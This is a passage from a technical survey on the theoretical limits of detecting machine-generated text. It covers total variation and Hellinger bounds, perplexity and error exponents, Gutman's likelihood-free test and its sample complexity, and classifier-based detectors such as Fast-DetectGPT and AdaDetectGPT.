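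The 1/TV² figure is therefore always a sufficient number of texts. Chakraborty and colleagues write it with Ω, which normally means that at least this order of magnitude is necessary, but the separate texts show that fewer can be enough. Their proof also treats the AUROC ceiling as an equality. Replacing it with the lowest possible value, ½ + TVₖ/2, less than doubles the number of texts, so the theorem still holds as a statement about how many are sufficient.

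If TV = 0.1, any detector needs at least 29 texts to bring the summed error down to 0.05. A human text and a machine text can be drawn together so that they are identical with probability 1 − TV, while each still follows its own source. Repeating this for k texts makes the two collections identical with probability (1 − TV)ᵏ, and no detector can tell identical collections apart, so the summed error is at least 0.9ᵏ. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) uses this kind of coupling argument to bound the TV of long texts made by joining shorter independent ones. It also allows for a human-like share α in the machine text, which reduces TV to (1 − α)TV in its exponential bounds. If α is one half, the number of texts the bounds require quadruples.

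The gap between 29 and 380 has a simple explanation: TV is the wrong measure for repeated observations. As *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out, the TV for k texts does not follow from the TV for one. The squared Hellinger distance does this job better. It is the sum of (√P(y) − √Q(y))² over all texts, and the number of texts needed for a fixed error is proportional to its inverse, up to a constant factor. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) gives its range for a known TV:

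TV² ≤ squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 TV

At TV = 0.1, the range runs from 0.01 to 0.2. The two coins lie almost exactly at the lower end and the separate texts at the upper end. Rare but unmistakable signs of a machine therefore give more evidence per text than a slight shift in a common habit. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) extends the theory to unequal error targets, which are usual when a false accusation is worse than a miss. The formula then uses other members of the Hellinger family, or equivalent divergences.

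### Why one long text is different

Sadasivan and colleagues object to applying this result to the sentences of a single document, because those sentences are often correlated. They add that a teacher can hardly ask for several essays per assignment, and that a bot's owner may write some of its posts.

More text may not lower the minimum error if the samples are not independent. Suppose a writing service makes a random choice before each essay, writing exactly as people do 90% of the time and otherwise using a style that no person would use. TV is then 0.1 at any essay length, because 90% of the service's essays follow P throughout. If the service makes a new choice for every post, 29 posts from an account are enough to bring the summed error below 5%. The summed error stays at 90%, however many posts there are, if the service chooses only once for the whole account.

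Schnell states the general rule that extending a text cannot increase the best detector's error, but the error is guaranteed to approach zero only under further assumptions about how the sources differ as the text continues.

Chakraborty and colleagues give a theorem for dependent sentences. They divide a document into independent blocks, one for each topic, and use a number ρ for how strongly each sentence depends on the average of the earlier ones in its block. The detector needs more sentences as ρ increases, and the error bound in the proof holds only while ρ is small compared with TV. With TV = 0.1 and blocks of ten sentences, ρ must be below about 0.056. Above that limit, the theorem gives no guarantee at any document length, so it doesn't support the claim that detection is possible for every TV above zero. Ordinary paragraphs probably exceed the limit, although ρ is hard to measure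 because the theorem treats sentences as numbers that can be averaged.

### Perplexity and the error exponent

A different approach relates detection to how well a model predicts human text. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, fix the FPR at some level and ask how fast the FNR of the best detector falls as the text gets longer. If the n tokens are independent, a classical result known as Stein's lemma gives

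FNR ≈ exp(−n D(P‖Q))

D(P‖Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for one token, the average of log(P/Q) over human text, where P is the human distribution and Q is the machine distribution. Each additional token multiplies the false negative rate by roughly the same factor, which D(P‖Q) determines.

The link to language models comes from splitting D into two parts:

D(P‖Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P)

H(P, Q) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log Q over human text. Developers routinely measure it, often as perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy. H(P) is the entropy of human language, the lowest cross-entropy any model can reach. Nobody knows its exact value, but it is the same for every model, so it cancels in a comparison of two models. The model with the lower perplexity is therefore harder to detect.

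If the lowest possible perplexity is 18 and a model reaches 20, D is log(20/18) = 0.105 per token, and the formula gives about 0.00003 at 100 tokens. If a model reaches 18.2, D is 0.011 and the formula gives 0.33 for the same number of tokens.

These values are not forecasts of the FNR, because Stein's lemma gives only its rate of decline for very long texts and ignores everything that changes more slowly. For the two coins, the divergence is 0.020, so the formula gives an FNR of about 0.05% after 380 tosses. The actual FNR, at an FPR of 2.5%, is also about 2.5%, some fifty times higher.

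The result for independent tokens is a theorem, and the identity for D is simple algebra. For dependent tokens, Varshney and colleagues cite a more general theorem that replaces D with the average log-likelihood ratio per token, provided that this average converges. Contrary to their remark, independence doesn't always make the test easier, so the formula isn't always a bound for real text. If a machine used every word as often as people do but put the words in random order, a detector that treated tokens as independent would find no difference, while a reader would notice at once.

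In the second half of their paper, Varshney and colleagues try to predict detectability for a class of future models, and these results rest on conjectures. They treat human language as stationary (its statistics are the same at every point of a text) and ergodic (one long enough sample reveals all of its averages). Their model language generator predicts each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, using counts from a training corpus. An existing theorem shows that such a generator comes close to the true source as the corpus grows, but the distance it uses is the share of tokens that one would have to change to turn one source's text into the other's. To reach the error exponent, they need to convert that distance into a KL divergence.

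Conjecture 1 states that the divergence between two sequences is at most a constant times the square of the distance between them, and Conjecture 2 uses this to bound the exponent. Varshney and colleagues prove neither, and Conjecture 1 cannot be right as printed. For m tosses of the two coins, the divergence is 0.02m and the squared distance is 0.01, so the constant would have to grow with m. A version that divides the divergence by the length might still hold, with conditions to rule out tokens to which the model assigns zero probability. Until someone proves such a version, the claim that detection must get harder at a known rate as training corpora grow remains unproven.

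Even the proved part is a poor guide to today's chatbots, because Q must be the source that actually produces the text. Developers usually report perplexity for a model trained only to predict text, with its probabilities unchanged. They then tune the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This tuning can make its writing better but less like a random sample of human writing, which raises D without changing the published perplexity.

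The sampling method has a similar effect. Suppose that people choose between two words with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that a model has learned this perfectly, so that D is zero. Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which shifts probability towards likely tokens, as Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari explain in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025). At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and D rises to 0.115 per token, which makes even this perfect model easy to detect. If the software samples only from the 40 likeliest tokens, many human texts become impossible under Q and D is infinite. Consistent with this, Ippolito and colleagues found that GPT-2 was easier to detect with that restriction than without it.

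### Exponential bounds for dependent tokens

Radvand and colleagues narrow the question to whether one particular model, A, wrote a text, which lets them prove exponential bounds without assuming independence. Their null hypothesis is that a person or another model wrote it.

The test compares two averages over the text. The first is the average surprise of its tokens, where a token's surprise is −log of the probability A gave it. The second is the average entropy of A's next-token distribution at each position, which is the expected surprise of a token sampled from A. If A wrote the text, the two averages should nearly agree, so the detector flags the text if they differ by no more than a tolerance t.

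When A is the author, the difference at each position has an expected value of zero, given everything that came before. The running sum of these differences is called a martingale, and it stays near zero even though every token depends on the earlier ones. Radvand and colleagues use this to show that the FNR falls exponentially with n. They show that the FPR does too if they also assume that, on text by anyone else, the expected surprise of the author's tokens under A differs from A's entropy by some minimum amount.

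For the opposite direction, they consider two sources with independent tokens and show that every test has

FPR + FNR ≥ ½ exp(−n D)

where D is the divergence of the machine source from the human one for a single token, as in Stein's lemma. So for some pairs of sources, no test can improve faster than exponentially.

The upper and lower bounds have the same form but can differ greatly in value. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a generous tolerance of t = 1, the upper bound guarantees an FNR of 5% only at about 29,000 tokens. In experiments, the test did far better, catching between 72% and 100% of machine texts of 300 tokens at an FPR of at most 1%, depending on the model and the type of writing. The lower bound can also be far from the true error. For 380 tosses of the two coins, it is 0.0002, while the true summed error is 0.05.

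The minimum difference is also a strong condition, because two sources can differ greatly and still produce the same average surprise under A. A person whose writing has the same average surprise as A's would be flagged, even though a likelihood-ratio test with access to both sources could tell them apart. The theory also uses A's probabilities given the prompt, and an instructor who receives an essay usually doesn't have the prompt.

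### Which claims hold

Perfect detection is impossible if there is even one text that both a person and a model might write. This follows from Le Cam's bound and needs no assumption about progress in AI. The claim is weak, because a total variation distance of 0.999999 between the human and machine text distributions rules out perfect detection but still allows a detector that is almost never wrong.

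The stronger claim, that detection must eventually fail, needs TV to fall towards zero. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, goes furthest here and calls perfect detection "fundamentally unattainable" once machine text converges to human text. The argument combines the ½(1 − TV) formula with Pinsker's inequality,

TV ≤ √(D/2),

where D is now the divergence for the whole text. Training lowers D, so TV should fall as well. Ganie adds an analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the mathematical conclusion doesn't depend on it.

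The lowest error a detector could reach depends on how closely the model's text distribution matches the human one. By Pinsker's inequality, a total variation distance (TV) of at most 0.1 is guaranteed if the KL divergence over the entire text is at most 0.02 nats. Divergences add up over tokens, so for a 400-token essay the average must be no more than 0.00005 nats per token. The model's perplexity would have to be within 0.005% of the lowest possible value, and nobody could tune the model or lower its temperature afterwards. A small gap per token can therefore still produce a large TV over the whole essay.

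Sadasivan and colleagues state convergence as an assumption and support it with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the true source. In the second, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2. There are far too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group. The estimated TV was lower for larger models.

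This evidence is weak because such coarse groups hide most differences between texts. The estimate is therefore only a lower bound on the true TV, and a fall in that bound doesn't show that TV itself is falling. More recent measurements suggest the opposite of convergence. The two detectors that caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts in the tests of Desai and colleagues had an FPR near zero, which puts the TV between those collections at about 0.97 or more, even though the models behind such texts are far more capable than GPT-2. Greater ability evidently doesn't have to bring a model's text closer to human writing, at least when nobody is trying to hide the machine's involvement. A person who edits the output, or trains a model to imitate one writer, can create a Q with a much lower TV, and the ceiling on detector performance then applies to that Q. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*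 (2026) observes that the argument also takes the human distribution as known, while real writers vary.

Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that detection is possible holds when the detector has many independent texts from one unchanging source and P and Q differ. If the difference is small, the detector can need hundreds of texts. The claim extends to a single essay only if we assume that the essay keeps adding new evidence as it goes on.

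Schnell finds no contradiction between the two camps, and their theorems are compatible, because one limits what a detector can do with a given TV and the other describes how TV grows with more evidence. The camps disagree about how large TV is for real texts, which only measurement can settle. The theorems also assume that the detector knows P and Q, whereas a working detector has to estimate the difference between them from sample texts and will do worse.

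## Testing when the sources are known only through sample texts

The likelihood-ratio test requires the exact values of P(y) and Q(y), which nobody knows for a real essay y. A developer has only N tokens of human text and N tokens of machine text, and the machine text usually comes from several models and unknown prompts.

A developer usually can't estimate the likelihood ratio of a whole text from its counts in the two corpora, because a 400-token essay will almost certainly occur in neither. A developer can instead count single words and multiply their ratios as if words were independent, but the estimates are unreliable for rare words. If a word in the essay occurs once in the machine corpus and never in the human one, its estimated ratio is infinite and that word alone decides the classification. Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, suggest limiting how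 much any one symbol can add to or subtract from the log-likelihood ratio.

Ziv (1988) studied the problem under the name "classification with empirically observed statistics" and related it to universal data compression, which shortens a sequence without knowing its source. Gutman (1989) proposed a test and proved it optimal by one criterion. Both analyses assumed a fixed set of symbols and increasingly long sequences. Gerber and Polyanskiy later studied the problem as "likelihood-free hypothesis testing" and asked how many samples a test needs to reach a given error rate. One of their examples is the search for the Higgs boson, in which physicists could simulate collisions with and without the particle but couldn't compute the probability of the data under either theory.

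### Gutman's test step by step

Gutman's test works on a finite set of symbols, such as the words of a vocabulary, and treats them as independent draws. With r = N/n for the length ratio, it has four steps:

1. Count how often each symbol a occurs in the human corpus and in the text. Dividing by N and n gives the shares p(a) and y(a).
2. Compute each symbol's share in the corpus and the text together, m(a) = [r p(a) + y(a)] / (1 + r).
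3. Compute the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, GJS = r D(p‖m) + D(y‖m), where D is the KL divergence.
4. Answer "machine" if GJS exceeds a threshold λ, and "human" otherwise.

If one source produced both the corpus and the text, p and y should both lie close to m, and GJS should be near zero. Haghifam, Tan and Khisti (2019) explain in *Sequential Classification with Empirically Observed Statistics* that GJS is the right distance because it gives the exponential rate at which the error probabilities fall and accounts for the different lengths of the two sequences. GJS is also linked to Ziv's work on compression, since n × GJS is the extra length, in nats, of a compressed file that uses one code for the corpus and the text together instead of a separate code for each. SurpMark, a detector covered in the next section, applies GJS to text.

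### A word in 9 of 20 sentences

A small example needs only two symbols, "the sentence contains a certain word" and "it doesn't". The word occurs in 300 of 1,000 human sentences, 500 of 1,000 machine sentences and 9 of the 20 sentences in an essay. Here n and N count sentences, so r is 50. The word's share in the human corpus and the essay together is 309/1,020 = 0.303, which gives

GJS = 50 × D(0.30‖0.303) + D(0.45‖0.303) = 0.001 + 0.048 = 0.049

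The same calculation with the machine corpus gives 0.005, so the essay is closer to the machine corpus. The table repeats the calculation with 10 training sentences per class. The word appears in 3 of the human sentences and 5 of the machine sentences.

| | 1,000 sentences per class | 10 sentences per class |
|---|---|---|
| Length ratio r | 50 | 0.5 |
| GJS between essay and human corpus | 0.049 | 0.016 |
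| GJS between essay and machine corpus | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Difference × 20 sentences | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Ratio in favour of "machine" | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The last row is e raised to the row above it. It compares the two hypotheses, each using the word frequencies that best fit all the sentences under that hypothesis. If the frequencies were known to be exactly 30% and 50%, the likelihood ratio would be 2.45. With 1,000 sentences per class, the evidence is almost as strong as it would be with known sources, but with 10 it nearly disappears. The shares in the corpora and the essay are the same in both columns, but the evidence is weaker with 10 sentences because 3 out of 10 is compatible with a wide range of true frequencies, including 45%.

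Gutman's test uses only the first GJS row. When a person wrote the text, 2n × GJS approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, here with one degree of freedom, and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Setting λ to 3.84/40 = 0.096 gives an FPR of about 5%. The essay scores 0.049, which is below λ, so the test classifies it as human, even though the word's frequency in the essay is much closer to its frequency in the machine corpus than in the human corpus.

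### In what sense the test is optimal

Zhou, Tan and Motani state Gutman's theorem for all tests whose FPR falls at least as fast as exp(−λn) for every possible pair of sources. Among these tests, Gutman's has the lowest FNR for any particular pair. The theorem concerns the limit of long texts, with the vocabulary and the ratio N/n held fixed. Later researchers call this optimality in the generalised Neyman-Pearson sense. *Exponentially Consistent Low Complexity Tests for Statistical Sequence Matching* (2026) still takes Gutman's test as its starting point.

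The condition "for every possible pair" is needed because a developer doesn't know which pair produced the corpora. It also explains why the rule doesn't use the machine corpus. Any machine corpus would be unsurprising under some machine source, so a guarantee against the worst possible machine source has to rest on the human corpus and the text alone.

The guarantee covers only false positives. If λ is larger than the GJS of the true sources, the test labels nearly every machine text as human once the texts are long enough. *Fundamental bounds on efficiency-confidence trade-off for transductive conformal prediction* (2025) controls both errors by running Gutman's test once against each corpus. The result is a set of labels, which can contain "human", "machine", both or neither.

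Gutman also described a version of the test with a third result, "no decision". *Achievable Error Exponents for Two-Phase Multiple Classification* (Zhou, Diao and Bai, 2022) describes this version as comparing the text with every corpus and returning "no decision" when the text is close to more than one. Both error rates then fall at least as fast as exp(−λn), and no other fixed-length test with that property returns "no decision" less often. At λ = 0.096, the essay in the example is close to both corpora, so this version would leave it undecided. The paper adds a second phase, which uses more data to reach a decision on undecided cases. This is practical for a platform that can wait for more posts, but not for an instructor who has only one finished essay.

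Haghifam and colleagues check the text after every symbol. They stop as soon as n × GJS between the text and either corpus passes a limit, and choose the other corpus as the source. In one run with a three-symbol alphabet and training sequences of 400 symbols, the test stopped after 141 test symbols and chose correctly.

### How the exponent depends on N/n

Zhou, Tan and Motani ask how fast the FPR can fall for every pair of sources while the FNR for one particular pair stays at or below a chosen level ε. Their answer is

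λ\*(n) = GJS(P, Q, r) + √(W/n) × Φ⁻¹(ε) + O(log n / n)

The first term is the rate for very long texts. In the second term, W measures how much the evidence varies from symbol to symbol:

W = r Var_P[log(P/M)] + Var_Q[log(Q/M)], with M = (rP + Q)/(1 + r)

Φ⁻¹(ε) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability ε, for example −0.84 for ε = 20%. It is negative when ε is below one half, so detection on texts of ordinary length is worse than the first term alone would imply. Gutman's test achieves both terms, which makes it "second-order optimal".

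The first term grows with r. The next table shows it for the example word, with true frequencies of 30% and 50%.

| Training sentences per test sentence (r) | Exponent | Share of the known-source value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0075 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.042 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.057 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.079 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.085 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 0.087 | 100% |

As r grows, GJS approaches D(Q‖P), the rate at which the likelihood-ratio test's FPR falls when the FNR stays fixed. As r goes to zero, so does GJS. A corpus that is very short relative to the text therefore cannot make the FPR fall exponentially, however long the text gets.

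The second term matters a lot for an essay. At r = 50 and an allowed FNR of 20%, it is −0.079 for 20 sentences, which cancels almost all of the 0.085. The formula then gives exp(−20 × 0.0065), an FPR of 88%. With 100 sentences it gives 0.7%, but even that is a rough guide, because log n / n is 0.046 at n = 100, nearly as large as the formula's exponent of 0.050. Zhou, Tan and Motani checked their approximation by simulation on sources with two symbols. For frequencies of 20% and 40% and an intended FNR of 20%, the simulated FNR came close to 20% as the test sequences grew from 1,000 to 5,000 symbols.

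A university would more likely cap the FPR at a fixed level and ask how fast the FNR falls. For Gutman's test, that rate is a Rényi divergence,

−(1 + r) log Σ P(a)^(r/(1+r)) Q(a)^(1/(1+r))

which approaches D(P‖Q), the exponent in Stein's lemma, as r grows. For the same word it is 0.043 at r = 1, about half of the limit of 0.082.

Gutman's exponents approach the known-source values but do not reach them at any finite r. A developer can do better with enough human text that P is effectively known, even if the machine source is known only through a sample. For this case, Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2022), in *Universal Neyman-Pearson Classification with a Known Hypothesis*, construct a test that uses both P and the machine sample. Its error exponents equal those of the likelihood-ratio test once N/n passes a finite value that depends on the two sources.

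### Trading text length against corpus size

An exponent describes how errors shrink as everything grows. Gerber and Polyanskiy instead fix the error rate, at 5% for instance, and ask which combinations of N and n can achieve it. They consider all pairs of sources that are at least a given distance apart, so their requirements hold for the hardest pair. TV here is the distance between the two sources for a single symbol, not for a whole text. Up to constant factors, a test exists if and only if

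- n ≥ 1/TV²
- N ≥ G
- N × n ≥ G²

The goodness-of-fit sample size G is the number of samples needed to tell whether an unknown source equals a known one or differs from it by at least TV in total variation distance. For a vocabulary of V symbols, none with probability much above 1/V, G is of order √V/TV².

With 10,000 words and a TV of 0.1, G is 10,000, and the conditions give the following orders of magnitude.

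| Length of text n | Tokens needed in each corpus N |
|---|---|
| 10 | No corpus is large enough |
| 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

A text of 100 words is close to the shortest that a detector could handle even with known sources. Testing it from samples requires corpora of about a million words each, which is roughly the amount needed to estimate P and Q to within the distance between them. No method can test so short a text without learning both sources in full.

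A text of 1,000 words reduces the required corpus size to a tenth. The corpora are then too small to show what P and Q look like but large enough to show which of them the text resembles. No length of text can reduce the requirement below 10,000 words, because even an endless text would only reveal its own source perfectly, and the developer would still have to decide whether a small human corpus came from that source.

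Gerber and Polyanskiy's test sums the squared differences between the word frequencies of the text and those of each corpus, and chooses the corpus with the smaller sum. Each sum is very noisy when the text is short, because it includes the squared frequencies of the text's own words, which vary a lot from one short text to another. But the same squares appear in both sums and cancel when the test subtracts one from the other, so the difference can be reliable even when neither sum is.

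The two corpora need not be equally large. A developer may have plenty of human writing but only a little output from a model released last week. Kumar, Pote and Scarlett (2026) derive the sample sizes needed in this case in *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*. If the sources are far apart and the vocabulary has V symbols, V samples from one source and V^(3/4) from the other are enough to classify a text of about V^(1/4) symbols. Cutting the larger corpus to the size of the smaller, or ignoring the smaller one, would raise the required text length to about √V. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, leaving out constants and logarithms, 10,000 human words and 1,000 machine words are enough to classify a text of about 10 words rather than 100. Enlarging the larger corpus beyond V samples does not reduce these requirements further.

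### Classifiers and batches of texts

A trained classifier can replace the squared distances. In *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) study a test that trains a classifier on half of the data to label single symbols as human or machine, then counts how many of the remaining test symbols are labeled "machine". They prove that this count is optimal or nearly so in the worst case, although they had expected yes-or-no labels to lose information because the likelihood-ratio test adds up real numbers.

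The most accurate classifier isn't necessarily the best one for this purpose. For example, one classifier might look for a phrase found in 60% of machine sentences and 50% of human ones. With equally many of each, it labels 55% of sentences correctly. Another that looks for a phrase found in 8% of machine sentences and no human ones labels 54% correctly. To bring both its error rates down to 5%, a test based on the first phrase needs about 265 sentences, while one based on the second needs 36. Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy therefore recommend training for the power of the final test instead of accuracy.

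A "symbol" in this theory can also be an entire text. In *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023) point out that the problem is ordinary classification when n = 1 and reduces to the likelihood-ratio test when training data are unlimited. A neural detector that gives a complete essay a single score works at n = 1, so it can't use additional test samples to make up for a small training corpus. A platform that scores 50 posts from one account can do so if all the posts come from one source.

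They also allow for accounts that mix the two sources. If only a share δ of the items is machine-made, the number of test items must grow at least in proportion to 1/δ². Their experiments show the trade-off between N and n in real data. One looks for images from a diffusion model hidden among the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. None of the experiments used text.

### The cost of ignoring the machine corpus

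Gerber and Polyanskiy criticise Gutman's test for discarding one of the two corpora. The test only checks whether the text and the human corpus come from the same source, which statisticians call two-sample testing.

In the example with 20 sentences, Gutman's test at λ = 0.096 flags an essay as machine-written if the word occurs in at least 11 sentences or in 2 or fewer. A count of 2 is unusual for a person but would be far more unusual for the machine, yet the test attributes the essay to the machine. The machine corpus would show that only high counts point to a machine, so a detector that also used it could flag only essays with the word in 10 or more sentences. If the corpora show the true frequencies, both rules have an FPR of about 5%, but the rule that uses both corpora catches 59% of machine essays, while Gutman's catches 41%.

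The loss can be much larger with a big vocabulary. Two-sample testing requires both N and n to be at least of order G. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a TV of 0.1, Gutman's test therefore needs a text of about 10,000 words, however large the human corpus is. If each corpus has a million words, a test that uses both can work with a text of 100 words. When the text is at least as long as the corpora, the two problems are equally hard up to a constant factor, and the criticism no longer applies. But essays are nearly always far shorter than training corpora.

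This is consistent with Gutman's theorem because the conditions differ. Gutman requires an exponentially small FPR against every machine source, including those almost identical to the human source, and keeps the vocabulary fixed. Gerber and Polyanskiy accept a fixed error rate, require the sources to differ by at least a given TV distance, and let the vocabulary grow. Their conditions are more realistic for a detector.

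### Why rare words change the rates

A 400-token essay can contain at most 400 of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, but theorems for a fixed vocabulary assume the text is long enough for every token to occur many times.

The size of the problem is easiest to see when the human source is known and the test flags a text if D(y‖P) exceeds λ. This is Hoeffding's test, to which Gutman's reduces when r is unlimited. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas give its FPR for long texts as a constant times

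n^((V − 3)/2) × exp(−λn)

For two symbols, the first factor has little effect. For GPT-2's vocabulary and λ = 0.1, it outweighs the exponential until n reaches about 3.8 million tokens, so we can't infer the FPR on an essay from an exponent of 0.1. Gerber and Polyanskiy make the same objection to the second-order formula, whose error term O(log n / n) depends on the vocabulary size in a way the theorem doesn't specify.

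In *Classification with High-Dimensional Sparse Samples*, Huang and Meyn (2012) therefore let the vocabulary size V grow with N and n. They assume that every symbol has a probability of order 1/V and that the sources stay a fixed distance apart. The error can then go to zero if and only if V becomes small compared with both N² and N × n.

The condition comes from counting how often words match. If a corpus of N = 1,000 words and a text of n = 100 words are both drawn evenly from a vocabulary of V = 10,000 words, they have about N × n / V = 10 matches. A word in the text that matches nothing carries no information, because the corpora don't show which source uses it more often. If no word in the text occurs twice or appears in either corpus, no detector can beat guessing in the worst case. The N² condition arises similarly, because a corpus in which no word occurs twice looks the same whether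 its source uses some words more often or all of them equally.

When V is much larger than both N and n, the lowest possible error behaves like

exp(−J × min(N², N × n) / V)

for some constant J, where the fixed-vocabulary theory would have exp(−λn). Twice the vocabulary now halves the exponent. Longer texts help only until n reaches the order of N, after which the corpus size sets the limit. A larger corpus always helps.

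Huang and Meyn also find that the squared-distance test's error goes to zero more slowly than the best possible rate, because one word that happens to occur unusually often in a corpus can greatly change the sum. They avoid this with a test that counts only words occurring exactly twice in one sequence and not in the other, or once in each, and they prove that its error falls at the best rate up to the constant J. The difference may not matter much at an FPR of 5%, but it could for a university that tolerates only one false accusation in 10,000.

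### How far real text departs from the assumptions

The assumption that no word dominates is false for English, as Huang and Meyn admit. "The" makes up about 5% of English prose, which in a vocabulary of 50,257 is about 2,500 times the average word frequency. The exponent they guarantee shrinks by the square of this multiple, a factor of about six million, so the guarantee is practically useless for real word frequencies. Their test might perform much better than the guarantee.

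The frequencies of common words are easy to estimate from a small corpus, so a machine habit involving them is easy to find. But common words also produce many matches that don't help tell the sources apart. In the hardest cases that Kumar and colleagues construct, both sources use a group of frequent words equally often, and matches among these words hide the few informative ones.

Gerber and Polyanskiy also have a result for arbitrary word frequencies, which multiplies the required N by √a and the required N × n by a, where a is the smaller of V/N and V/n, but at least 1. Both factors equal 1 when either the corpus or the text has at least as many tokens as the vocabulary, as nearly every training corpus does. For GPT-2's vocabulary, a TV of 0.1 per token and a 400-token essay, the required N is about 1.3 million tokens per corpus, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ippolito and colleagues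 had up to 48 million, so unequal word frequencies alone are not a serious obstacle.

Dependence between words is harder to handle because counts of single tokens ignore word order. Gutman extended the theory to Markov sources, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, but a detector then has to count sequences of tokens, and there are far more possible sequences than single tokens. The next table applies Huang and Meyn's ratio to Ippolito and colleagues' largest setting, with 48 million training tokens per class and texts of 192 tokens.

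| Symbol | Possible symbols V | N × n / V |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,257 | 183,000 |
| Two tokens in a row | 2.5 billion | 3.6 |
| Three tokens in a row | 127 trillion | 0.00007 |

By this measure, the corpora are ample for single tokens, barely adequate for pairs and far too small for triples. The comparison is too pessimistic for real prose, where a few phrases recur constantly and most triples never occur. Still, a detector can't learn much about word order from raw counts of long sequences. It has to group sequences into fewer features, or use a model that can score sequences that don't appear in the corpora.

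## How working detectors learn their decision rule from labelled texts

Most working detectors build on a language model because it can assign a probability to word sequences that appear in neither the human nor the machine corpus. It can do this because it has learned from far more text than a detector's developer could collect. Methods range from retraining the whole model on the labelled texts to storing only a small summary of each corpus and comparing new texts with it.

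### Fine-tuned classifiers

The most direct design modifies a language model to output a score for a text. Developers often start with BERT or its successor RoBERTa, which turn each token of a text into a vector that also depends on the surrounding tokens. They add a layer that combines these vectors into one number z and converts it into a score s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy on the human and machine corpora. To test a new text, the detector runs the network once and compares s with a threshold.

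With ideal training, as explained earlier, s is the probability that the text is machine-made. If the corpora hold equally many texts, that probability is Q(y)/[P(y) + Q(y)], and so

s / (1 − s) = Q(y) / P(y)

When the two corpora are the same size, the odds equal the likelihood ratio, and z is its logarithm. A score of 0.98, for example, gives a ratio of 0.98/0.02, or 49. The network estimates this ratio for a complete text without estimating P or Q, because estimating either would be infeasible for a 400-token essay. If the corpora differ in size, the developer has to divide the odds by the number of machine texts per human text to get the ratio.

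A real network falls short of this ideal. Let L(s) be the average cross-entropy of a score on new texts, L\* the lowest possible value, s₁ the best score that the chosen type of network can express, and s₂ the score that training actually produces. Then

L(s₂) − L\* = [L(s₁) − L\*] + [L(s₂) − L(s₁)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which more data cannot remove. The second is the estimation error, which shrinks as the corpora grow, provided training finds the best fit.

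The earlier example with four possible essays shows both. Essays A, B, C and D have likelihood ratios of 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4, and their ideal scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose a simple classifier can't tell A from B or C from D. Its best scores are 0.3 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second. If a small training sample contains too few machine texts among A and B and too many among C and D, the classifier may learn 0.2 and 0.8 instead.

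| Classifier | Scores for A, B, C, D | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.846 |
| Best simple classifier | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.881 |
| Simple classifier, small sample | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.922 |

The approximation error is 0.035 bits and the estimation error is 0.041 bits. At a threshold of 0.5, neither changes the result, because all three classifiers flag C and D. At a stricter threshold, the approximation error hurts performance. The ideal classifier can flag D alone, with an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 40%, while the simple one has to flag both C and D, with an FPR of 30%, or flag nothing.

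A large network can use word order, phrasing and structure, so its approximation error is probably small. Its estimation error is the greater worry, although pretraining reduces it because the network doesn't have to learn English from the labelled texts. The network also estimates the ratio only for the Q in its training corpus. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.56 on GPT-4o text for each of two RoBERTa classifiers that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output.

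### AdaDetectGPT learns how to weigh probabilities

A second design leaves the language model unchanged and learns only how to use its probabilities. The usual starting point is Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no labelled texts to compute its score. At each position, it takes the log-probability of the token in the text and subtracts the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model. It then adds up these differences and divides the sum by its standard deviation, which gives a score that tends to be higher for machine text.

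AdaDetectGPT first passes every log-probability through a function w, which its developers call a witness function:

S(Y) = Σ [w(log q(yₜ)) − μₜ] / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here q(yₜ) is the token's probability given the preceding text, and μₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of w for a token drawn from the model at position t. Setting w(x) = x gives Fast-DetectGPT.

Zhou and colleagues motivate w with an unconvincing example, a language of two tokens that a machine uses almost equally often. The average difference between human and machine log-probabilities is then close to zero, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the effect. With two tokens, w can only reverse the sign of the score.

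Suppose a model chooses among three tokens, picking a common word 60% of the time, a medium one 30% and a rare one 10%, while people pick them 70%, 13.7% and 16.3% of the time. The average log-probability under the model is −0.898 for both machine and human text, so Fast-DetectGPT can't use it to tell them apart, however long the text. A function w that is 1 for the medium word and 0 for the others averages 0.30 on machine text and 0.137 on human text, a difference that is easy to detect in a long passage.

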